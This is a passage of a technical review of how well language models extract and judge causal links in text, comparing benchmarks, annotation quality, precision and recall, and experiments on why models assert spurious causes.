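| Kimi K2 | 78% / 25% | 27% / 24% | 52% / 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% / 23% | 28% / 22% | 51% / 51% |
| QwQ 32B | 73% / 21% | 27% / 20% | 48% / 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% / 18% | 23% / 17% | 29% / 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% / 11% | 19% / 11% | 22% / 41% |

Under the main scoring, all ten models have far higher precision than recall, but the two measures use different references. For precision, the judge compared each link with both the diagram and the text and kept the higher score, with partial credit for loose matches. For recall, only links in the diagram counted, and central links counted for more. When Saklad and colleagues scored everything against the diagram alone, Opus 4.5's precision fell from 85% to 35%, while its recall hardly changed. GPT 5.2's recall was higher than its precision under this diagram-only scoring.

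The models missed most of the diagram's links mainly because they listed other links instead. Their lists were not especially short. Recall divided by precision gives the number of links listed for each true one. By that measure, Opus 4.5 listed about 30 links and GPT 5.2 about 42, for diagrams that averaged 37 links. Being given the number of variables may have helped the models produce lists of a normal length.

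Most of those other links had some basis in the paper. The judge found textual support for 88% of Opus 4.5's links but a match in the diagram for only 33%. With the diagram as the reference, about two thirds of the links are spurious. With the text as the reference, it is about one in eight. Authors choose what to draw, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that a link is false. The judge's standards matter too: on the same outputs, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper is inconsistent about which of them was more generous.)

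No reader could recover every diagram in full, because about 12% of the variables never appear in the text, even indirectly. If these are spread evenly, only 77% of the links have both variables in the text. The models also missed links that a reader could find. One paper, on farming in China's Qinba Mountains, calls land and climate "fundamental conditions for agricultural production" and names sunshine, precipitation and arable land. Its diagram has an arrow from each of the three to total grain output. DeepSeek R1 left sunshine and precipitation out of its final graph, although it had mentioned precipitation in its reasoning. It included arable land but linked it to the growing of cash crops.

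### How much depends on finding the events

Saklad and colleagues also ran the test with the names of all the variables supplied, so the models had only to decide which ones to connect. Scored against the diagram alone, Opus 4.5's F1 nearly doubled, from 0.297 without the names to 0.551 with them, though the comparison is imperfect because a judge matched the links in one case and a program in the other. Saklad and colleagues instead compared the 0.551 with 0.535, the model's F1 without the names under the generous main scoring. From that small rise, they concluded that causal reasoning, rather than identifying the variables, is the main difficulty.

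A gain of that size is plausible because a model can find a link only if it has found both variables that the link connects. Opus 4.5 found 60% of the diagram's variables. If it found each one independently, it would have both variables for only 36% of the links. It may therefore have missed many links because it didn't pick out the same variables as the authors, rather than because it was cautious about causes.

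When given the variable names, the strongest models asserted about as many links as the diagrams contain, while Llama 3.1 8B asserted almost twice as many. Smaller models can evidently produce too many links in this format too when they don't have to find the variables.

In one test, newer models still missed more causal links than they invented. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, asked models to extract causal links from about 10,000 posts each on Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. They gave the models a fixed list of variables and took the reference links from official reports written after the storms. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 64% and a recall of 45% on Irma, and 66% and 37% on Harvey. Grok 4.3, which could also search for posts itself, had similar precision but higher recall, with 57% on Irma and 44% on Harvey.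 Some of the links the models missed may be in the reports but not in any of the posts.

Jeong and colleagues then gave the models only posts with no useful information about the disaster. GPT-5.5 still produced causal links. For Irma, all of them matched the official reports, giving 100% precision and 28% recall. For Harvey, its precision was 47%. Grok 4.3 declined to draw a graph for Harvey but drew one for Irma with 80% precision. The posts did not support these links, so the models must have supplied them from general knowledge. Such links can match a reference that describes the world, so high precision against it does not prove that a model read the text carefully.

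### Missing answers and missing links

Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, tested 13 open models on short passages from 12 datasets. In the extraction part, the models had to copy out the phrases that name each cause and effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best, with a mean score of 47%. Anuyah and colleagues sorted its answers into categories:

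| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% |
| Missing | 35.7% |
| Incorrect | 6.1% |
| Invented content | 4.5% |
| Cause and effect swapped | 4.1% |
| False negative | 3.2% |
| Other categories, including false positives | 0.9% |

The model missed causal relations eight times as often as it invented them, but the test's design made that result likely. Every passage in the extraction part contained a causal link, so the model could not invent one in a text that had none. It could only add links to a passage that already had some, or get the wording wrong.

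"Missing" may also include cases where the model gave no usable answer. Anuyah and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek models' many missing values to reasoning that used up the permitted length before the models answered. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave a usable answer to only 207 of 729 items in one of the yes-or-no tests under the plainest prompt. The separate category for false negatives, at 3.2%, is another sign that "missing" covers more than overlooked links.

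In the detection part, models only had to say whether a passage contained a causal link. Some passages contained none, so false positives were possible. In a set where every sentence contained a causal word, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the best models, recognised 91% of the causal sentences but also accepted 65% of the non-causal ones. "The cause of the rash is unknown" is an example of a non-causal sentence with a causal word. Among non-causal sentences without such words, the model accepted 33%. Some of these false positives are defensible, because the annotators used strict rules and counted reported claims as non-causal.

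Qwen2.5-Coder-32B behaved differently on the sentences with causal words. When asked to reason step by step, it answered all 729 items but accepted only 30% of the causal sentences and 19% of the others. It is the only model with a published breakdown of extraction errors, and it leaned towards "no" on these yes-or-no questions too. Its omissions in extraction may therefore come from the model as much as from the format.

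### Extracting claims from interviews

Analysts who evaluate aid programmes collect causal claims from interviews and join them into maps. Causal Map (2025), which makes software for this work, announced a validation study by two of its team members in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology*. According to the company's summary, they used GPT-4 on 163 statements from an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. They told the model to list every causal claim with a supporting quotation, then revised the list in further passes.

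GPT-4 produced 180 links, and 84% of them passed all four checks: the right cause and effect, a real causal claim, nothing hypothetical and the correct direction. When given a partial list of labels from earlier human coding, it produced 172 links, and 87% passed. These figures are similar to the main ReCITE precision and, like it, measure whether the text supports a link.

The study gives much less information about recall. The raters compared only how many links the model and human analysts had found, because analysts can reasonably divide the same story into more or fewer links. Two lists of equal length may contain quite different links, and the detailed maps did differ, although the overview maps were broadly similar. The sample was small and fairly easy, and the rating was informal.

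### The two formats on the same texts

All these tests differ from the closed-question tests in their texts, models and reference labels, so a direct comparison has to hold all three constant. Gao and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and sentences from EventStoryLine. They tried four open prompts and counted a link as correct if its cause and effect each shared at least one word with the reference. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision.

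| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Asserted links per true link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question | 27.6% | 80.2% | 2.9 |
| List all cause-effect pairs | 4.8% | 16.3% | 3.4 |
| Extract the pairs, or answer "None" | 6.9% | 8.0% | 1.2 |
| Extract the pairs, or answer "No" | 14.1% | 10.4% | 0.7 |
| List the events related to a named event | 6.3% | 54.0% | 8.6 |

Recall fell under every open prompt, but precision fell too, so the lower recall did not bring higher precision. Only one of the four prompts led GPT-3.5 to list fewer links than the reference labels contain. The two prompts that offered "None" or "No" as an answer produced the shortest lists, though they also differed from the others in other ways. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the added task of finding the events, which GPT-3.5 did badly.

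Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed comparison in *Generation or Judgement?*, using the task of finding which utterance in a conversation caused the emotion in another, such as the piece of news that made someone angry. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in different formats on the same three datasets. In one format, the model read the whole conversation and listed every emotion and its causes. In another, it answered a yes-or-no question about each pair of utterances. The table gives precision and then recall. In the last two columns, the possible causes were limited to the emotional utterance itself and the four before it, which include 87–94% of the true causes.

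| Dataset | List, all pairs | Yes/no, all pairs | List, nearby pairs | Yes/no, nearby pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECF | 60% / 54% | 51% / 74% | 65% / 51% | 68% / 57% |
| ConvECPE | 28% / 24% | 33% / 79% | 50% / 32% | 58% / 57% |
| RECCON | 50% / 55% | 52% / 66% | 57% / 56% | 64% / 55% |

With all pairs included, yes-or-no questions raised recall on every dataset, by 11 to 56 points. On ECF and ConvECPE, as expected, the lists contained fewer links than the reference labels and the yes-or-no answers contained more. The change was largest on ConvECPE, where the list had 451 correct links and about 1,130 false ones, while the yes-or-no questions gave about 1,520 correct links and 3,050 false ones. Precision still rose slightly, because such a small share of the listed links had been correct.

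Limiting the questions to nearby utterances removed the surplus. The yes-or-no answers then contained slightly fewer links than the reference labels on all three datasets, and precision was higher than with the list. A fine-tuned model can therefore answer closed questions without producing too many links if most of the unlikely pairs are left out. Fine-tuning probably helps too, as it did with BERT.

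### Why the format could change the error

A closed question names a possible causal link, and the model only has to agree if the link seems plausible. In open extraction, the model has to identify links itself, and it can easily omit one because nothing in the prompt points to it. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tests it separately from other explanations.

Feng and colleagues came closest by changing the task one step at a time for a single fine-tuned model. They measured recall after each step:

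1. The model listed all the links in the conversation.
2. They told it which utterance expressed the emotion and what the emotion was. Recall rose by 2–16 points.
3. They also listed the possible causes, and the model chose among them. Recall rose by another 3–25 points.
4. They asked about each possible cause separately. Recall rose by another 31–55 points, to 93–98%.

By the third step, the prompt already named every possible cause, but most of the gain came later, when the model had to give an answer on each one. That favours the idea that lists make omission easy over the idea that mentioning a link invites agreement. Feng and colleagues read the last figure as evidence that the model recognises nearly all true links, but high recall could also come from a greater readiness to say "yes".

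The model also omitted more links when there were more to list. Its list included an emotion's cause 52% of the time when there was only one, but was complete in only 8% of cases with three or more. When asked yes-or-no questions about one pair at a time, the model found all of the causes in 23% of those cases, so part of the difficulty remains even without listing.

The number of possible pairs explains another part of the contrast. A diagram with 25 variables has 600 ordered pairs, of which about 37 are links in an average ReCITE paper. Asking about every pair gives a model 563 chances to assert a false link. If it wrongly answered "yes" to 30% of those pairs, it would assert about 169 false links. Opus 4.5, given the variable names and the paper, listed about 34 links in all, of which about 14 were false. The 30% is an assumption, so the difference between 169 and 14 does not measure the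 effect of the format. But a list of 34 links can contain at most 34 false ones, even if the model would accept many more when asked about each pair separately.

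## How far human labels can show that a link is false

Every precision figure depends on human judgments. An apparent false positive may be a link that the annotators disagreed about or never considered, so incomplete labels can make a model look less precise than it is. In the event datasets, plausible gaps in the labels could double the lowest published figures, but a precision of 6% would still be poor if doubled.

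### How the annotators worked

For Causal-TimeBank, Mirza and Tonelli compared two annotators' links on five documents, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × links both annotators marked / (first annotator's links + second annotator's links)

With one annotator's labels as the reference, the other's labels get an F1 of 0.73. This is a rough estimate, because five documents would contain only about nine links at the dataset's average of 1.7 per document.

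Two experts annotated EventStoryLine. Caselli and Vossen report that the experts' annotations had an average Dice score of 0.64 over four topics, ranging from 0.48 for a prison escape to 0.72 for a shooting. If both experts marked the same number of links, more than a third of each expert's links were missing from the other's list.

For MAVEN-ERE, three people annotated each document and the majority decided. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.695. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it is not directly comparable with Dice. If two annotators each mark a share b of the pairs, then Dice = kappa + (1 − kappa) × b. For any b up to 17%, Dice is between 0.70 and 0.75.

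| Dataset | Agreement | Pairs the annotators considered | Indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank | Dice 0.73 | Pairs joined by explicit causal wording | Only if the wording is explicit |
| EventStoryLine | Dice 0.64 | Pairs the experts picked out themselves | Only if the experts marked them |
| MAVEN-ERE | Kappa 0.70 | Pairs in which one event began before the other | A program added them |

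One human annotator scored against another would thus have a precision of very roughly 64–75%, while GPT-4's precision on the same datasets was between 6% and 27% in 2023. Ordinary disagreement between people cannot explain a gap that large. But the comparison somewhat favors the annotators, who had guidelines and often training, whereas Gao and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 whether there was a causal relationship between two words.

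### What an unmarked pair can mean

An unmarked pair may be one that nobody examined. Caselli and Vossen let their experts choose which pairs to mark, because examining every pair would have meant building a very large graph. In MAVEN-ERE, the annotators considered only pairs that earlier annotators had put in a suitable time order. The earlier annotators placed events on separate timelines when the order was unclear, as often happens with opinions, intentions and hypotheses, so nobody judged whether such events were causally related.

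The annotators may also have disagreed. In MAVEN-ERE, a link rejected by two annotators out of three gets the same label as one rejected by all three.

Other pairs are unmarked because an annotation rule excludes them. The Causal-TimeBank guidelines by Mirza and colleagues exclude verbs such as "kill", whose meaning already includes a cause, so annotators don't mark a shooting that killed someone as causal unless the text has further causal wording.

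Indirect causes are another source of mismatch. Suppose an earthquake made a building collapse and the collapse injured people. In MAVEN-ERE, annotators could mark those two links and let a program add the link from the earthquake to the injuries. In EventStoryLine, the experts had to mark that third link themselves. The third link would count as an error in the graphs that Kumar and colleagues used, each taken from a single published model.

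Caselli and Inel (2018), in *Crowdsourcing StoryLines*, measured how many links the EventStoryLine experts had missed. They showed 1,204 sentences to paid online workers, 15 per sentence, and asked them to tick every statement of the form "A causes B" or "A is caused by B" that they considered valid. Caselli and Inel scored each statement from 0 to 1 by how many workers ticked it, giving more weight to reliable workers. They then inspected about a fifth of the pairs that the workers had marked and the experts had not.

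| Minimum score | Pairs the workers marked | Of these, not marked by the experts | Valid on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 440 | 134 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 827 | 342 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1,456 | 757 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2,328 | 1,420 | 50% |

The experts labeled 1,540 of the 7,778 event pairs in these sentences as causal. At the lowest threshold, the workers marked about 705 valid pairs that the experts had not, so about 11% of the pairs the experts left unmarked were causal. The workers' precision was 39% against the experts' labels, but it rises to 69% if the valid extra pairs are counted as correct.

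The 11% could be too high or too low. Nobody inspected pairs with scores below 0.5, and some of those may also be causal. But the inspectors were judging pairs that workers had already chosen, which may have made them more willing to accept a link, and they used a loose, common-sense idea of causation. Even so, they rejected some pairs for clear reasons. For example, one sentence described a deadly earthquake in a region that a tsunami had devastated in 2004, and workers had linked the new deaths to the old earthquake.

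### How much missing labels change precision

In the earlier projection for GPT-4 on Causal-TimeBank, all 7,358 unmarked pairs counted as non-causal. Suppose instead that 5% of them, or 368, are actually causal, and that GPT-4 answers "yes" for these at the same rate as for the 298 marked pairs.

| | Original labels | With 368 hidden causal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct links asserted | 290 | 648 |
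| False links asserted | 4,480 | 4,120 |
| Precision | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Specificity | 39.1% | 41.0% |

Precision more than doubles because the hidden causal pairs outnumber the marked ones. Specificity hardly changes because 368 pairs are a small part of the non-causal class. GPT-4 would still produce more than six false links for each correct one.

The calculation works for any dataset. If h is the share of "non-causal" pairs that are really causal, r is recall and s is specificity, then:

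share of false positives that are really correct = h × r / (1 − s)

Here that is 0.05 × 0.974 / 0.609, or 8%. The formula assumes that the model recognises hidden causal pairs as easily as marked ones. Hidden pairs may be harder to recognise, since Causal-TimeBank's annotators marked only explicitly worded links. If GPT-4 accepted hidden pairs only 61% of the time, the same rate as for other unmarked pairs, precision would be 11%.

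The 5% is an assumption. The right figure depends on what counts as a cause, and would be much lower under Causal-TimeBank's own rules than under a definition that includes implied causes. If the 11% from EventStoryLine applied to Causal-TimeBank, GPT-4's precision there would be about 23%. For its precision to reach 50%, about 29% of the unmarked pairs would have to be causal. On EventStoryLine itself, with the 11% figure, GPT-4's precision would be about 40% rather than 27%.

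Some of the 298 marked links could also be wrong, but that matters less here. If a quarter of them were, precision would fall only from 6.1% to 4.6%.

Missing labels probably also distort comparisons between models. A model fine-tuned on one of these datasets can learn which kinds of pairs its annotators tended to leave unmarked. GPT-4 had no such examples, so incomplete labels would lower its score more.

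### Grading causes instead of answering yes or no

Some disagreement arises because a cause can be partial or weak. In *CRAB*, Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) had at least seven workers grade the causal link between each of 2,730 pairs of events from 20 news stories on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three experts then reviewed the 27% of pairs with the most doubtful grades and reached an alpha of 0.70. But they had seen the workers' average and had to choose between neighbouring grades, so the higher figure is not evidence that people would agree independently.

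In the final grades, 12% of pairs scored below 20, 36% between 20 and 50, 26% between 50 and 80, and 27% above 80. Converting these grades to yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, 88% of the pairs count as causal, compared with 52% at 50 and 27% at 80. A model's measured precision would vary with the cut-off, even if its answers stayed the same.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and a small open model. They report that the models tended to give stronger grades than people, choosing "high" where people had chosen "medium", and "medium" where people had chosen "no causality". The overall shift was small for GPT-4. Its published precision and recall for each grade imply that it put about 56% of pairs in the top two grades, compared with 52% for people. It also chose "no causality" for about 410 pairs, compared with 324 for people.

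The instructions may explain part of the difference. The workers' instructions defined 51–80, the "medium" grade, as meaning that one event was responsible for the other through intermediate events. GPT-4's prompt described the same grade as "might have been responsible". For a definite but indirect cause, a worker following the instructions would choose "medium", while GPT-4 could reasonably choose "high".

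Averaged grades also hide whether people agreed. An average of 50 may mean that everyone saw a partial cause, or that half saw a strong cause and half saw none. Cui, Mouchel and Faltings (2025), in *Uncertainty in Causality*, a survey, treat these as different quantities. Causal strength is how much the cause changes the chance of the effect, for example P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause). Uncertainty is how spread out the possible answers are, which entropy can measure:

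uncertainty = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each answer, such as "causes", "prevents" or "no link". Cui and colleagues discuss entropy for a model's predictions, but it can also be calculated for annotators' votes. A three-to-zero vote has an entropy of 0, and a two-to-one vote has 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. If dataset makers published the votes, others could check whether a model's false positives fall mainly on disputed pairs.

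### When doubtful cases count as non-causal

Anuyah and colleagues told their eight annotators, who worked in two groups of four, to label a sentence non-causal whenever they were uncertain. The same label applied if the sentence reported someone's belief, described a hypothetical case, or used a vague expression such as "It causes". A senior reviewer and the researchers settled disagreements, and the final dataset includes only items with full agreement.

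Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of at least 0.758. But a shared default label for doubtful sentences can raise agreement by itself, because annotators who are unsure all choose that label. Their agreement doesn't show that those sentences describe no causal link.

The rule also conflicts with other datasets. Anuyah and colleagues give "The article links coffee to longevity" as an example of a sentence that is not truly causal, but the Causal-TimeBank guidelines list "link" among the verbs that express causation. The guidelines also treat "Drinking may cause memory loss" as causal and mark it as uncertain.

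A made-up set of 400 clearly causal sentences, 400 clearly non-causal ones and 200 doubtful ones shows how the default affects scores. A liberal model answers "yes" to 90% of the causal sentences, 20% of the non-causal ones and 70% of the doubtful ones. A cautious model answers "yes" to 70%, 5% and 20%, respectively. The table gives precision, recall and F1.

| Treatment of doubtful sentences | Liberal model | Cautious model |
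|---|---|---|
| Count as non-causal | 62% / 90% / 73% | 82% / 70% / 76% |
| Leave out | 82% / 90% / 86% | 93% / 70% / 80% |
| Count as causal | 86% / 83% / 85% | 94% / 53% / 68% |

Counting doubtful sentences as non-causal, instead of leaving them out, lowers precision by 20 points for the liberal model and 11 for the cautious one. This default also reverses their order on F1. The cautious model has higher precision in every row, so the default exaggerates a real difference in precision.

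Keeping only unanimous items has a partly opposite effect. It removes sentences that annotators disagreed about, many of which a liberal model would probably have labelled causal. The only doubtful sentences left are those on which every annotator applied the default. Real documents also contain disputed cases, so a model will probably score better on a unanimous set than it performs in use.

### What the text claims and what is true

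Some scoring errors arise because annotators label what a text claims, while the model judges whether the claim is true. García Corral, Béchara and colleagues, in *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?* (2025), give the example "I couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla took over the runway." The sentence states a causal link, but Gemma-7B, a small Google model, called it non-causal because Godzilla does not exist. An annotator would count that answer as a missed link.

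To see how common this is, García Corral and colleagues asked nine models whether sentences expressed a causal link. They used 527 sentences from United Nations speeches, 50 from fake news, and 50 about events too recent to be in the models' training data. The table gives F1 averaged over classes for six of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | UN speeches | Fake news | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
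| GPT-4o | 83% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79% | 39% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 61% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 28% | 58% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 did about as well on fake news as on later events, so there is little sign that false claims in particular misled them. The Llama models did much worse on fake news. Llama-3.1-405B had the biggest fall, although García Corral and colleagues conclude that larger models follow the text more faithfully. Part of that fall may come from refusals, since it would not process sentences that mentioned genocide. Its accuracy fell much less, from 79% to 60%. (The paper prints the second figure as 6% but gives the drop as 19 points.) With 50 sentences per set, differences of a few points mean little.

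García Corral and colleagues also report finding no widespread causal hallucination. Their published figures are weak evidence for this, because precision and recall appear to be averaged over the causal and non-causal classes. GPT-3.5's average precision of 76% and recall of 62% on the UN speeches could result from a strong tendency to answer "yes" or an equally strong one to answer "no".

A model lowers its recall when it rejects a false claim that the text states, and lowers its precision when it adds a true link that the text never states, as GPT-5.5 did with uninformative posts about Hurricane Irma.

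Annotators cannot settle whether a causal link exists in the world just by reading one document more carefully. Cui and colleagues call this doubt ontological uncertainty. In their example, a patient's blood pressure falls after they take a new medicine, which may or may not be the cause. They suggest reducing the doubt with clearer concepts, more context or controlled experiments. A "non-causal" label on that patient's clinical note could show, at most, that the note contains no claim that the medicine caused the fall.

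## Experiments on why models assert too many causes

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why language models assert spurious causal links: the text they learn from, later training on human feedback, shortcuts in reading, agreement with the user, and requests for practical advice. Researchers have tested each one by changing it, or something close to it, and recording how the answers changed. But only the experiment on feedback training used the event-pair datasets from the closed-question tests, and it used a small, old model. How much each cause adds to the false positives of current models is unknown.

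### What the training text states and leaves out

Gao and colleagues suggested that reporting bias in training text is a likely explanation for GPT-4's low precision, but they did not test this. Writers often state that one event led to another but seldom state that two events were unrelated, so a model that learns from their text would see many examples of causal pairs and few of non-causal ones.

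Testing it requires access to a model's training text, which most companies keep private. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, used two models whose training text is public, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. In OLMo's text, the statement that smoking causes lung cancer occurs 13,652 times and the reverse occurs 99 times. Across all the relations they searched for, correct statements were about 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

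The models also did better on relations that their training text states often. On six published causal graphs, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85 for OLMo and 0.40 for BLOOM. Feng and colleagues calculated these figures from averages over a few frequency bands, which usually gives a stronger correlation than single questions would. The counts are also only indirect evidence about reporting bias, because they cover reversed statements, whereas the explanation by Gao and colleagues depends on how rare denials such as "A does not cause B" are.

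Feng and colleagues tested the effect of denials. They invented 100 causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke" and inserted 1,000 statements of each into ordinary documents. They then added up to 1,000 statements that reversed or denied each relation, and trained OLMo further on the result. The more contradicting statements they added, the less often OLMo answered "yes" when asked about the original relation. So how often a model asserts a link depends on how often its training text contradicts that link. But reporting bias can explain spurious links in news reports only if denials also make a model less likely to assert links between other pairs, because no text has ever discussed most of the non-causal pairs in a news report.

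Joshi, Saparov and colleagues came closer to testing that in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models on sentences about the order of numbered events, such as "event10 happened before event12", that stated no causes. The models then had to choose between "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and no causal relation. The models picked the earlier event as the cause more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, an example of the post hoc fallacy, which infers a cause from time order alone. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did so more often than the smallest.

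Joshi and colleagues then added sentences stating that some events caused others and that some did not. After this training, the model chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y" even for pairs that these sentences did not cover, as reporting bias would predict. But they added the causal statements and the denials together, so either could be responsible. The test pairs were all causal in the hidden graph behind the sentences, so the model's new answer was wrong, even though it had stopped drawing a conclusion that time order could not justify. The experiment shows that explicit statements can make a model less ready to assert links, but not whether they help it tell causal pairs from non-causal ones.

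### Training on human feedback

Developers usually train a chat model further on people's judgments of which answers are better. Gao and colleagues suspected that this step leads models to assert too many causes, because OpenAI's successive models answered "yes" more and more often to questions about everyday events. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they trained FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model from 2022 with fewer than a billion parameters, on a public set of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They then repeated the event-pair tests.

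OpenAI's models allow a second comparison, because text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 after further training on feedback. The table gives the scores before and after that training for both comparisons.

| Model and dataset | Recall | Specificity | Causal hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, EventStoryLine | 91.1% → 97.9% | 18.6% → 1.5% | 73 → 96 |
| FLAN-T5-Large, Causal-TimeBank | 82.6% → 99.0% | 23.0% → 0.9% | 60 → 98 |
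| FLAN-T5-Large, MAVEN-ERE | 93.5% → 99.4% | 12.8% → 0.8% | 81 → 99 |
| text-davinci, EventStoryLine | 80.0% → 74.4% | 43.1% → 67.7% | 37 → 7 |
| text-davinci, Causal-TimeBank | 75.2% → 64.4% | 41.9% → 71.9% | 33 → −8 |
| text-davinci, MAVEN-ERE | 92.9% → 75.1% | 21.2% → 53.6% | 72 → 22 |
| text-davinci, e-CARE | 18.5% → 41.0% | 95.2% → 86.4% | −77 → −45 |
| text-davinci, COPA | 55.6% → 80.4% | 92.4% → 82.3% | −37 → −2 |

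After feedback training, FLAN-T5-Large answered "yes" to nearly every pair in all three datasets. But the model could barely tell causal from non-causal pairs to begin with: its mean accuracies were 53% to 55%. A model with better reading comprehension might not respond to the training in the same way.

Gao and colleagues point out that only about 10% of the questions about "why" in the preference data contained the word "not", and that the preferred answers contained "yes" about twice as often as "no". The excess of "yes" could make a model answer "yes" to any question, whether or not it concerned causes. They don't report rewording the test so that "no" meant "causal", which would have shown whether the bias was towards causes or just towards the word "yes".

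In OpenAI's models, the same kind of training coincided with the opposite change on event pairs. Specificity rose by 25 to 32 points on the three event datasets. On e-CARE and COPA, where the model had leaned towards "no", it moved towards "yes". The causal hallucination rate moved closer to zero on all five datasets, and mean accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, but it is still strong evidence that feedback training doesn't always push models towards asserting causes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 later moved back towards "yes" on event pairs, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on conversations and did not disclose how it trained GPT-4.

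### Order of mention

A model may also rely on cues that often accompany causes, such as being mentioned first. Joshi and colleagues checked 40 familiar relations in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and found that the cause came first in 61% of the passages where the cause and effect appeared close together.

*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models depend on this order. Language models wrote short stories from known chains of events, following each chain either forwards or backwards. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The backward story begins with the fundraiser and explains that it was possible because the wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. It adds that the tasting came about because the exhibition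 had drawn a sophisticated audience.

Both links are explicit in the story, so the exhibition indirectly caused the fundraiser. A model that treats the first event mentioned as the cause gets this backwards. It outputs "yes" when asked whether the fundraiser caused the exhibition, which is a spurious link, and "no" when asked whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser, which misses a true one.

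GPT-4o answered very accurately on forward stories but did much worse on backward ones, where its accuracy fell further as the chains grew from 4 events to 20. The stories were clear, since graduate students recovered the right order from more than 98% of a sample of 150 stories. GPT-4o could also recover the order, but it did not use it when it answered directly. When it wrote out the whole chain and a program read the answers from the chain, it did as well on backward stories as on forward ones.

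This experiment is well controlled, but it accounts for only one type of false positive. Any two events in a chain are causally connected, so every false "yes" is a reversed link. Gao and colleagues' event-pair questions did not mention direction, so a model could reverse every link and still score perfectly. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, which did ask about direction, reversed links made up only 1.5% of the false positives. Confusion over order can therefore explain very little of the over-assertion in either test.

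Joshi and colleagues found a more extreme result on word order, but it is harder to interpret. They trained Llama 2 7B on sentences that always named the earlier event first. The model then favoured the true causal relation for 93% of pairs when the option read "X causes Y", but for only 2% when it read "Y is caused by X", which means the same thing. The pattern was nearly identical when they replaced the causal wording with neutral wording such as "X is related to Y". The model had evidently learned which name comes first, so the result is weak evidence about whether it infers causes from order. Reversing the order in a tenth of the training sentences weakened the effect.

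### Prior knowledge and invented conditions

A model may answer from prior knowledge about two events rather than from the text. Yamin and colleagues tested this with relations from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. They asked the model which relations would be unusual, such as streambank erosion leading to higher prices, and built stories from real sentences that stated the relations. Accuracy was 91% for ordinary relations and 52% for unusual ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the unusual relations only to 58%.

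These errors are missed links, because the story states a causal path and the model answers "no". The same happened in a made-up story in which a stressful job led, through lack of sleep, to greater happiness. Producing spurious links requires the opposite conflict, in which the text gives reasons to doubt a familiar causal relation.

Feng and colleagues tried that with 100 familiar relations from each of two collections. For each relation, GPT-4o wrote five scenarios that made the relation less likely to hold. For "rain causes flooding", a scenario might describe light rain in a city with good drainage. The table gives the share of "yes" answers with and without these scenarios.

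| Model | ConceptNet, no scenario | ConceptNet, weakening scenario | CauseNet, no scenario | CauseNet, weakening scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 66% | 10% | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 34% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 35% | 98% | 60% |

The scenario affected all three models' answers, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o still answered "yes" to most of the CauseNet questions. Not all of these answers are mistakes, because a scenario can make a relation less likely without ruling it out, and a model may have answered whether rain causes flooding in general. Llama3-8b answered "yes" far less often to the same questions, so the tendency to keep affirming a familiar relation differs greatly between models.

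Prior knowledge can also lead a model to add details that are not in the text. Gao and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to reason step by step about pairs from EventStoryLine and classified 100 wrong answers from each by hand. The most common fault, inventing a condition to connect the events, accounted for 31% of errors by text-davinci-003, 39% by GPT-3.5 and 45% by GPT-4.

One example from Gao and colleagues describes a man who had lost his job at an accounting firm, walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. For the pair "fleeing" and "walked", the model's written reasoning was that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was one, and that walking in therefore caused the fleeing. The reference label is non-causal. An invented step like this could connect almost any two events in a report, so it fits the false positives on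 event pairs much better than confusion over order does. The evidence is weaker, though, because Gao and colleagues classified errors without changing anything, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Agreement with the user

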